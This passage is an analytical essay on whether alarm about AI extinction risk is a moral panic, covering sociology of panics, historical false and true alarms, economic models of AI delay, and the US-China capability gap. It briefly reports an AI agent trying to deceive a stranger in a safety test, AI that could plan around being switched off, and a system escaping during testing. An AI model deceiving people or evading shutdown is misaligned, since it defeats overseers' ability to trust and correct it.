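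In 1994 Goode and Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist of five features: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. The alarm about AI clearly meets the first, which requires only that people be more worried than before. By November 2026 they were worried enough for AI oversight to matter in several congressional races.

Hostility means people turn on a particular group, whom Cohen called folk devils. The AI companies are the obvious candidates here, and Coxon's charge that two of them were "gambling with our lives" was hostile. But folk devils are usually outsiders with little power, and the head of an AI company can easily get a reply published.

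The consensus criterion fits less well, because it requires wide agreement that the threat is real and serious. Huang, Zuckerberg, Sacks and many academics reject the alarm. Garland thinks such agreement has become rare in general, and that disputes in which both sides can fight back are closer to culture wars than to moral panics.

Volatility means that the alarm flares up suddenly and may die down just as fast. Public attention to AI risk did jump within days in September 2026, but the fear is much older. In an interview for Bored Panda's *Fear Of Old Things When They Were New*, Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, traces it to Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the field, in the 1950s. Anslow offers this history as a reason to laugh at the fear, but a worry that has lasted seventy years isn't very volatile.

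The word "moral" fits awkwardly too. Cohen's guardians of society thought bad behaviour was endangering a way of life, whereas people who fear extinction mostly fear a physical hazard, like a nuclear accident. Some sociologists treat moral panics and fears of physical hazards as separate subjects. Garland warns against separating them too sharply, because fears about health often turn into judgements about how other people live.

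### Disproportion needs an estimate

A sensible reaction to a real danger could have all the features described so far. Only disproportion distinguishes a moral panic from such a reaction. Goode and Ben-Yehuda define disproportion as more concern than a realistic appraisal would support.

Researchers can often check whether alarm about crime is out of proportion to the threat. Garland describes the outcry in Britain in February 2007 after several teenagers died in shootings in south London. One politician spoke of "a collapse of authority", although murders and gun crime were falling, according to police figures. But murders had risen over the previous twenty years, so the answer depends on the period. Critics of the moral panic concept say that nobody can measure disproportion, and Goode replies that sociologists can. He is probably right about street crime, but there are no comparable statistics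 for judging whether alarm about human extinction is disproportionate.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on AI safety and thereby cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth. If that cut takes the chance from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, the money prevents 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, at $125 each. If the chance was only one in a billion to begin with, the money prevents less than one expected death, at a rate of $12.5 billion per life. The spending would be an exceptionally good use of public money in the first case and a hysterical waste in the second, even though the speeches, headlines and sums spent could be the same in both.

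Studying the people who are alarmed can't show whether their alarm is excessive. That takes an estimate of the danger, and anyone who has one can argue from it directly without mentioning panic. Sacks might be right that the alarm is excessive, but calling it a panic is not a reason to think so. Garland makes the related point that sociologists can't call a reaction excessive without some idea of what a fitting one would be, which they rarely provide.

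Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, planned another to show that child pornography on the internet was a minor problem. After looking at the evidence, he concluded that it was a serious and neglected one. His general view that social menaces are overblown had been a poor guide to this one.

A moral panic can also accompany a real danger. In the early 1990s Britain had a scare about satanic ritual abuse of children, which seems to have been pure fantasy, but ordinary child abuse was common. Similarly, some of what people say about AI could be hysterical even if Hinton's 10 per cent estimate were correct.

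Cohen later wrote about denial, the opposite mistake. People may say that nothing happened, that something happened but wasn't what it seemed, or that it happened but wasn't really bad. The theory that the attack on Hugging Face was only marketing looks a lot like the second. But calling someone a denier has the same weakness as calling them a panicker, because even an accurate low estimate of the risk would sound like denial to anyone who thought the risk was high.

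### What the Pessimists Archive collects

The Pessimists Archive, Andreessen's source, is a collection of old newspaper clippings. Anslow's stated aim is to cure fear of new things by looking back at earlier fears. Bored Panda reproduces a 1926 complaint that films, radio, cars and popular fiction had ruined pupils' concentration, and a 1927 report of a professor who examined thousands of mummies and blamed jazz for people's declining health. The collection runs up to the Furby, a talking toy that caused a small scare in 1999, according to Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017). Other writers keep similar lists. The World Economic Forum (2016) mentions the Victorian belief that telephones would make people deaf, and Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory.

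The clippings are funny, and there is no reason to doubt them. They show that newspaper alarm by itself is weak evidence of danger, since harmless inventions set it off too. But the collection has a selection problem. Anslow finds the clippings by searching scanned newspapers, and his collaborator Feifer (2018) describes reading old predictions of doom about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted", which are usually the ones that turned out fairly well.

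*AI risk and survivorship bias*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Andreessen and LeCun overlook the technologies that people abandoned after warnings about them proved right. Its example is airships. People who said that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so airships don't appear on lists of technologies that people foolishly feared. To illustrate with invented numbers, if newspapers had warned about 100 inventions and been right about 30, and people had abandoned only those 30, anyone who collected old warnings about things still in everyday use would find 70 false alarms and no true ones.

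Some feared technologies also became safer because people listened. The World Economic Forum's list includes a fear that sulphurous fumes were choking passengers on the London Underground. Trains then burned coal in the tunnels, and the railways later replaced them with electric ones. Andreessen's own list of past panics includes cars, yet road accidents now kill more than a million people a year. Most people think the benefits of cars outweigh the harm, but that doesn't make the early worries about safety foolish.

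Anslow is also an advocate. Organisations that want to defend technological progress support the Archive, and in McBride's *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech*, Anslow discusses the groups he thinks threaten AI's future. Feifer is more careful, conceding that today's fears may prove justified and claiming only that the record of such fears "is not strong".

### Orben's cycle

Orben (2020), a psychologist who studies how digital technology affects young people, offers a more scholarly account of why these fears come back in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. In her account, parents and the press start to worry about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists whether it does harm. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start from nothing each time. By the time they have an answer, people are worrying about the next technology, and the cycle begins again.

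Her own research supports the view that some of these fears were exaggerated. According to Future, she found that technology use shifts young people's well-being by less than half a per cent, about as much as eating potatoes. Opponents of regulation have welcomed this. The Washington think tank ITIF introduced its 2020 interview with her, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, with a complaint about "generations of fear mongers".

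But Orben's main complaint is that the science comes too late to help. She wants better research so that governments can act sooner when a technology needs steering. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague have since argued that research on digital harms, including those from AI, is too slow for governments to hold companies to account. Her method also can't be applied to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because it relies on measuring the well-being of large numbers of people who have already used a technology.

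### The warnings that were right

Many past warnings proved right but were acted on too late. British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. The European Environment Agency studied this delay, among many others, in its first review of missed warnings. Hundreds of thousands of people have died of mesothelioma, a cancer that comes from breathing in the fibres, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has a chapter on lead in petrol. Doctors had warned about it in the 1920s, but it went on damaging children's brains for decades.

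Ozone is a closer match for AI, because the warning came before anyone had seen the damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production. Molina and Rowland had an advantage over people who warn about AI, though, because they could write down the chemical reactions and other scientists could measure the ozone.

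These cases have their own selection problem, because people remember them for having come true. Gwern opens *Against Caring About Subtle Poisons* by asking whether, in the past thirty years, researchers have shown to the standard of a clinical trial that anything specific and unexpected is a subtle poison. Lead and asbestos are old examples, and a person who worried about every chemical in the news since then would have worried about a great many harmless ones. Neither archive shows how often warnings are right, which would require a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

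### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The closest thing to such a count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. While preparing its first volume, the European Environment Agency had asked industry for examples of needless precautions, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the fear and scientists now had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the danger wasn't there.

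| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Loss of the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and health |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics' lists of false alarms included the ozone layer and asbestos in schools, so anyone who relies on such lists should check them. But the count of four false alarms depends heavily on the rules for classifying cases. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms against 28 real risks. The false fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children, yet it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine.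 That rule makes sense in a study of regulation, but it excludes one of the best examples of the public panicking over nothing.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier paper on the same 88 cases also called risks real on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The earlier paper's table does contain some surprising verdicts, such as listing monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the US food regulator considers the flavouring generally safe.

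The 88 cases also aren't a random sample. Most came from a handful of books and articles by people who thought that governments regulate too much, and all 88 concern health or the environment. They can't show what share of all warnings are false, so Hansen and Tickner go further than their evidence allows when they conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

One of their four cases shows that a false alarm can lead to deaths. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Until then, every new strain of flu had led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the injection. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign caused some deaths.

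Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was unreasonable, given what scientists knew. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. Some members privately thought the vaccine would take too long to distribute. Buterin similarly proposes preparing an emergency cut in computing power and using it only at a critical moment.

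### Which past technologies to compare

The record looks very different depending on which technologies you count. People mostly feared that radio and jazz would spoil the mind or the character. Humanity would have survived even if all those fears had been correct. They may be a fair comparison for worries about chatbots and homework, but they are very weak evidence about extinction. Asbestos and lead are better comparisons for physical harm, though they hurt people slowly enough for doctors to notice the first victims.

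If AI becomes as important as Andreessen predicts, the history of the bicycle is a poor guide to its risks. Nuclear weapons and engineered germs are closer to it in scale, and hardly anyone calls worrying about them a moral panic.

Anslow made a more careful comparison in June 2026, likening the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos to a 1990s scare over SATAN, a program that scanned computer networks for weaknesses. The two have a lot in common, since both defenders and attackers could use them. But SATAN checked for known flaws and reported what it found. It couldn't have tried to deceive a stranger, as the Mythos 5 agent did in AISI's test. None of the technologies in the Archive could notice that someone meant to switch it off and plan around that.

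Still, humanity has survived every technology so far. Suppose there have been fifty important ones, each with the same chance of wiping us out. If that chance had been 10 per cent, we would have had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving all fifty. At 1 per cent each, we would have had a 61 per cent chance, and at 0.1 per cent, a 95 per cent chance. Our survival is therefore good evidence that ordinary technologies don't carry a 10 per cent risk, but it gives us little reason to think the risk is zero rather than 0.1 per cent.

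Any society that can study its own history will find that it has never died out, whether it was safe or merely lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of safety.

Accelerationists can fairly reply that if the absence of past catastrophe never counts as evidence against a warning, anyone can invent a new way for the world to end and demand that everyone stop work until someone disproves it. People have predicted the end of the world many times.

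The reply is right that an alarm needs more support than the fact that we couldn't survive being wrong, but there are better ways to reject a bad one than pointing to the record of past warnings. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. His colleagues answered him by calculating that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, not by arguing that earlier explosives had never done so. People who warn about AI can offer a mechanism and some experiments and incidents that partly fit it, which is more than most people who predicted catastrophe have had. But neither they nor the people who dismiss them have a calculation like the one that answered Teller.

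Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a disaster that people prevented. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong when the date changed. The danger may have been small, or the repairs may have worked. The European Environment Agency listed the millennium bug as a possible false alarm to examine later, according to edie. If AI turns out well after years of safety research, people will probably argue about whether the research prevented a disaster or the danger was small all along.

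### When the builders give the warning

In Cohen's account, the alarm came from editors and bishops, who had little to do with mods and rockers. Many of today's warnings about AI come from people who build it, including Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger. A common explanation for old panics is that people feared what they didn't understand, which is much less plausible here.

AI builders' warnings about their own technology also reverse the usual pattern for dangerous products. Michaels (2020) argues in *Science for Sale* that industries facing regulation prefer to dispute the science because this is easier and more effective than arguing about policy. Makers of tobacco and asbestos did so for decades. If the head of an asbestos company had told the public in 1930 that his product might kill them, most people would have taken it as evidence of the danger, even if they wondered what he had to gain.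 AI builders may also have something to gain from their warnings, so their word isn't conclusive.

AI researchers also disagree with one another about the risk. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's research group Google Brain, endorsed the Pessimists Archive and wondered whether it would include today's statements about extinction. LeCun, who also rejects the fear of machines taking over, did as much as almost anyone to develop the methods behind modern AI. The size of the risk also depends on how governments and rival companies behave, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on that.

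Edward Teller, who helped develop the atomic bomb, raised a false alarm that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The people who showed he was wrong understood the physics as well as he did and took his concern seriously enough to check it.

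## Does slowing AI cost lives? The economic models

Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The idea is that even a justified delay can kill people if it holds up something that would have saved them. This is probably the accelerationists' strongest argument, because it could be right even if AI is dangerous. Philosophers and economists have tried to quantify it.

### The price of a year

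According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Most of them die of medical problems, many of which come with age. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6.2 million more deaths. This holds even if the cures reach patients ten years after the AI, because delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year, and the people they would have saved in that year die.

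Extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Counting only them, a delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

(share of deaths AI would prevent × 62 million × years of delay) / 8 billion.

For a tenth of deaths and a one-year delay, the break-even reduction is about 0.08 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.92 per cent. The table gives the reduction for other assumptions.

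| Share of deaths AI would prevent | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 10 per cent | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 50 per cent | 0.4 | 4 |
| All | 0.8 | 8 |

If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay is justified when the existential risk is 10 per cent and a year of safety research would remove a fiftieth of it, lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, as Noah Smith believes, the research would have to remove more than three-quarters of it. If nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer, the delay may cause millions of deaths without reducing the risk. Andreessen is right that a delay can lead to a terrible number of deaths, but whether it is justified also depends on how large the risk is and how much the delay would reduce it.

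Counting years of life instead of lives favours delay, at least for ordinary cures. If the average person AI saves is old and gains ten years, while extinction would take forty years from the average person, the break-even reduction for a one-year delay falls from 0.08 points to 0.02. If AI could also reverse ageing, each person it saved might gain centuries, but extinction would take those centuries from everyone else, so this advantage for delay would mostly disappear.

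### Counting people who don't exist yet

Counting future generations changes the answer far more. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like an extreme case for acceleration. If humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay loses room for more than ten trillion human lives, even on Bostrom's most conservative estimate.

He points out that galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only 1 per cent of it, whereas extinction loses everything. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, a delay of a year or two hardly matters, and people should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed.

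Many people don't accept that people who may never exist count this much. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be conceived in future millennia. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the argument from future generations is unsuitable for democratic policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce the risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

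Bostrom also noted in 2003 that speed matters more if our duties are mainly to people who already exist, because they benefit from the new technology only if it arrives before they die. The economic models mostly cover this harder case.

### Jones on wealth and longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that makes it much richer. The paper appeared in a journal the following year (Jones, 2024).

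In Jones's simplest model, every year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, he uses US estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of losing a year of life is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it makes sense to use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, and it is best not to start. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show how a small disagreement about the danger can reverse the answer.

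How long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income makes people equally better off, Jones finds that society should use the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 per cent.

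In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts AI. He assumes that AI increases wealth and also cuts the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, and works out the largest risk worth taking.

| Benefit of each further doubling of income | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, and half the deaths | Infinite wealth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
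| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A short calculation shows why the middle row's entry for infinite wealth is so low. If each doubling of wealth helps half as much as the last, there is a ceiling on how well off money can make anyone. With Jones's figures, an average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Reaching the ceiling would justify a risk of one in seven if people would otherwise stay where they are. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver half of that benefit anyway, so the justifiable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent.

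This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and a 1 per cent chance of dying each year has the same effect as discounting by another 1 per cent. At a constant standard of living, the rest of a person's life is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That increase is worth a 25 per cent risk of losing everything, and growth accounts for the rest of the 29 per cent.

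So unless people value extra wealth almost as much when they are rich as when they are poor, the prospect of growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. The case for accepting a large risk depends on advances in medicine. Andreessen's claim about deaths is therefore a stronger argument than anything the manifesto says about growth. Jones also finds that the rich should be more cautious than the poor because they gain less from additional money, which implies that successful venture investors should be among the people least willing to take the risk.

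However, Jones compares using AI with never using it, and few people who want a slowdown want to give up AI for good. This matters most when he puts more weight on the future. If AI halves deaths and makes wealth infinite, the largest acceptable risk in the middle row then rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. A society that waited ten years would still get those longer lives for nearly all of its descendants. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer, but he leaves this out of his model. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. He later found a coding error in his own table of the best decisions, and once he corrected it, pausing was optimal in some cases.

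### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build AI anyway and asks what it is worth paying to make it safer. It begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of people. The United States in effect paid about 4 per cent of its yearly output to limit the deaths, mostly by giving up economic activity. US agencies value an average life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

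Under his rule, the ratio of safety spending to all other consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious inputs, this is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

The full model gives much larger amounts. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Counting only the interests of people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford that the risk includes both an engineered virus in the wrong hands and an AI that wipes people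 out itself.

Nobody knows how much each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the main unknowns. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. In his main case, spending is not worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.3 per cent. Someone who shares Smith's estimate of 0.1 per cent could therefore accept the model and still spend nothing. This is a respectable argument that the risk is too small to justify spending, but it depends on having a reason for the estimate.

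Jones weighs safety against consumption, but a slowdown that delayed cures would also cause deaths. His figures support generous spending on safety research more directly than they support any delay.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most careful defence of acceleration. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery tomorrow but will die fairly soon without it. We are all dying of something, and superintelligence might cure it. He therefore objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, where the safe choice is to put down the gun.

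He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that death rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once is therefore better for life expectancy than never launching it if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent, according to a table in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

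Few people would take a 90 per cent chance of dying tomorrow for a 10 per cent chance of living to 1,400, and Bostrom doesn't advise it. His later models allow for waiting, for caring less about the distant future and for disliking large gambles. His basic rule is that waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss a launch that would have gone well. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, he finds that the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is more than nine years. If research removes half the risk each year, the best delays are between two and four years. When safety research achieves almost nothing, he generally favours launching at once.

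These answers depend on a simplification that favours speed. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people now alive are not old. At that lower rate, his formula's best delay for a 20 per cent risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. For a 10 per cent risk, it grows from nothing to more than four years. Both delays would be somewhat shorter if the formula allowed for people's rising death rate as they age. So if Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is right and research can remove a tenth of the risk each year, a version of Bostrom's own model supports a substantial delay.

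He also finds that people should generally wait longer if they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, but should wait less if life after superintelligence would be twice as good. Old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off also favours speed.

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the finished system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Huang's advice to run fast and hold back unsafe products, and it has the same weakness, because a dangerous system could escape while researchers are still testing it.

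He also worries that a badly designed pause could make things worse. If governments paused too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban on building new systems, AI could advance in a dangerous jump once the ban ended. A short pause might also become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he adds that leads are now only a few months long.

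In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's argument should appeal to him more than to most people, but he is more worried that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65. A reader quoted in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would repeat the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it is worth examining as part of a better one.

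His calculation, like Jones's, also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Each person's chance of dying is one in ten in both cases, but if only 10 per cent of people die, most families, languages and countries survive, and the survivors can learn from the mistake. Jones acknowledges that many people would want to be more careful about a risk that everyone dies.

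### Is AI saving lives yet?

The break-even calculation began with the assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, but there is little evidence yet for any particular share. Jones mentions AI's use in protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images, but he doesn't say how many lives these have saved. He considers a halving of the death rate only as a hypothetical.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. An AI that designed it instantly would bring it to patients only two years sooner. If hospitals already had more promising drugs than they could test, getting the next one sooner might not save anyone. Accelerationists could answer that AI will also improve the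 trials, or that regulators should allow faster ones, but faster trials would help patients even without a more powerful model.

A slowdown would also affect some kinds of medical AI more than others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a specialised program that can't write emails or hack into companies. A rule that limited only the training of the most capable general models would not affect programs like it, and hospitals could keep using existing general models. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from specialised AI or from ordinary medical research. If one seemed near, he says, it would make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence, since more of us would live to see it.

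Holding back general AI models would probably slow some medical research, because they can read papers, write code and suggest experiments. A cut in the world's computing power, like the one Buterin proposed for emergencies, would also slow drug discovery unless governments made exceptions. A slowdown could therefore lead to deaths, but how many depends on what people slow down. "Slow AI by a year" could mean anything from a few months' extra testing of one model to switching off data centres, and the number of deaths could differ by a factor of thousands.

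### "A form of murder"

A count of lives lost isn't enough to support Andreessen's charge of murder, because most of us regularly pass up chances to speed up cures. Someone who spends money on a holiday could have given it to cancer research, and an investor who backs a video game could have backed a drug company. We might admire them more if they had chosen differently, but we don't generally consider them murderers.

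Andreessen could reply that a regulator blocks help, which is worse than failing to give it. If you stop someone from throwing a rope to a drowning man, you are much closer to killing the man than if you let him die by not throwing one yourself. That is a fair point against a regulator who blocks a safe medicine for a bad reason. But suppose you stop the rescuer because you think there is a real chance that his rope will pull everybody else off the pier. You may have misjudged the danger, and the man may drown because of it, but you were trying to save lives.

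Consent matters too. A patient with heart disease can refuse surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence makes the decision for everyone, including the young and healthy, who have the most to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. A gamble that is reasonable for a developer could therefore be bad for nearly everyone else.

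People who develop AI too fast could also be accused of costing lives. A company that took a 1 per cent chance of extinction to bring cures forward by a year would be responsible for 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die each year from all causes.

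## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The economic models assume humanity can pick one date for launching advanced AI. In practice, American and Chinese developers choose separately, and Sacks argues that if the Americans wait, the Chinese will overtake them. His argument has three premises: China is close behind, it wouldn't slow down too, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of hurrying.

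### How far behind is China?

In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and added that "every month counts", according to Fox Business. He didn't say in the reported remarks how he arrived at the figure, but several organisations have published measurements of the lead.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has been American. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in five fields. The newest figure is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October.

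| Source and period | Models compared | Ability tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Five fields | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed ones | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
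| CAISI, July 2026 | China's GLM-5.2 and American | General; hacking | 6; 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Sacks's estimate fits the direct comparisons of the two countries quite well. Epoch's much smaller figure, four months, is the gap between open and closed models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so it roughly indicates the gap between the countries, but some Chinese developers keep their models closed. AISI warns that its own result covers only hacking ability.

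The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI found an eight-month gap using tests it had committed to in advance, including some it keeps private so that developers can't easily train for them. Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

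The same problem came up in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat leading American models in tests of building web pages, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. AISI and CAISI then tested its hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32 per cent on 41 flaws in Chrome, against 76 per cent for the best American models. Those models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5.

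These measurements show how long China took to reach an older American level, and it may take more or less time to reach today's. They also leave out anything that developers in either country haven't released. Still, the first premise is broadly right, because China is months rather than years behind.

A seven-month lead would be enough for some kinds of slowdown. Suppose the US required three months of testing before each release, and companies worked on their next model in the meantime. Every American model would come out three months later, but the delays wouldn't add up, so the lead in released models would fall to four months and stay there. A one-year halt to all development would put the US five months behind if China carried on at the same speed. "An FDA for AI", which Sacks warned against, could mean a policy close to either of these.

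But China might slow down too. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's model Fable, The Decoder reports. If he is right, part of China's progress depends on American releases, and holding those back would slow both countries. Sacks could reply that a few months will matter far more once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because whoever is ahead then may gain a permanent lead.

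### Would China slow down too?

Sacks told CBS News it was "pretty clear" that the Chinese were "not going to stop". China does regulate AI. Since 2023 companies have generally had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. That is closer to an FDA for AI than anything in American law, and Chinese developers have still kept up. But the rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say, and they exempt research that doesn't reach the public, so they are little evidence that Beijing would hold back a powerful model because its developers might lose control of it.

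The two governments have begun to talk about that danger. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a safety channel. The channel is for urgent messages about AI incidents, and its details were still unsettled when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, from Brazil's Veja. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed at the meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In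 Military Situations* (2026).

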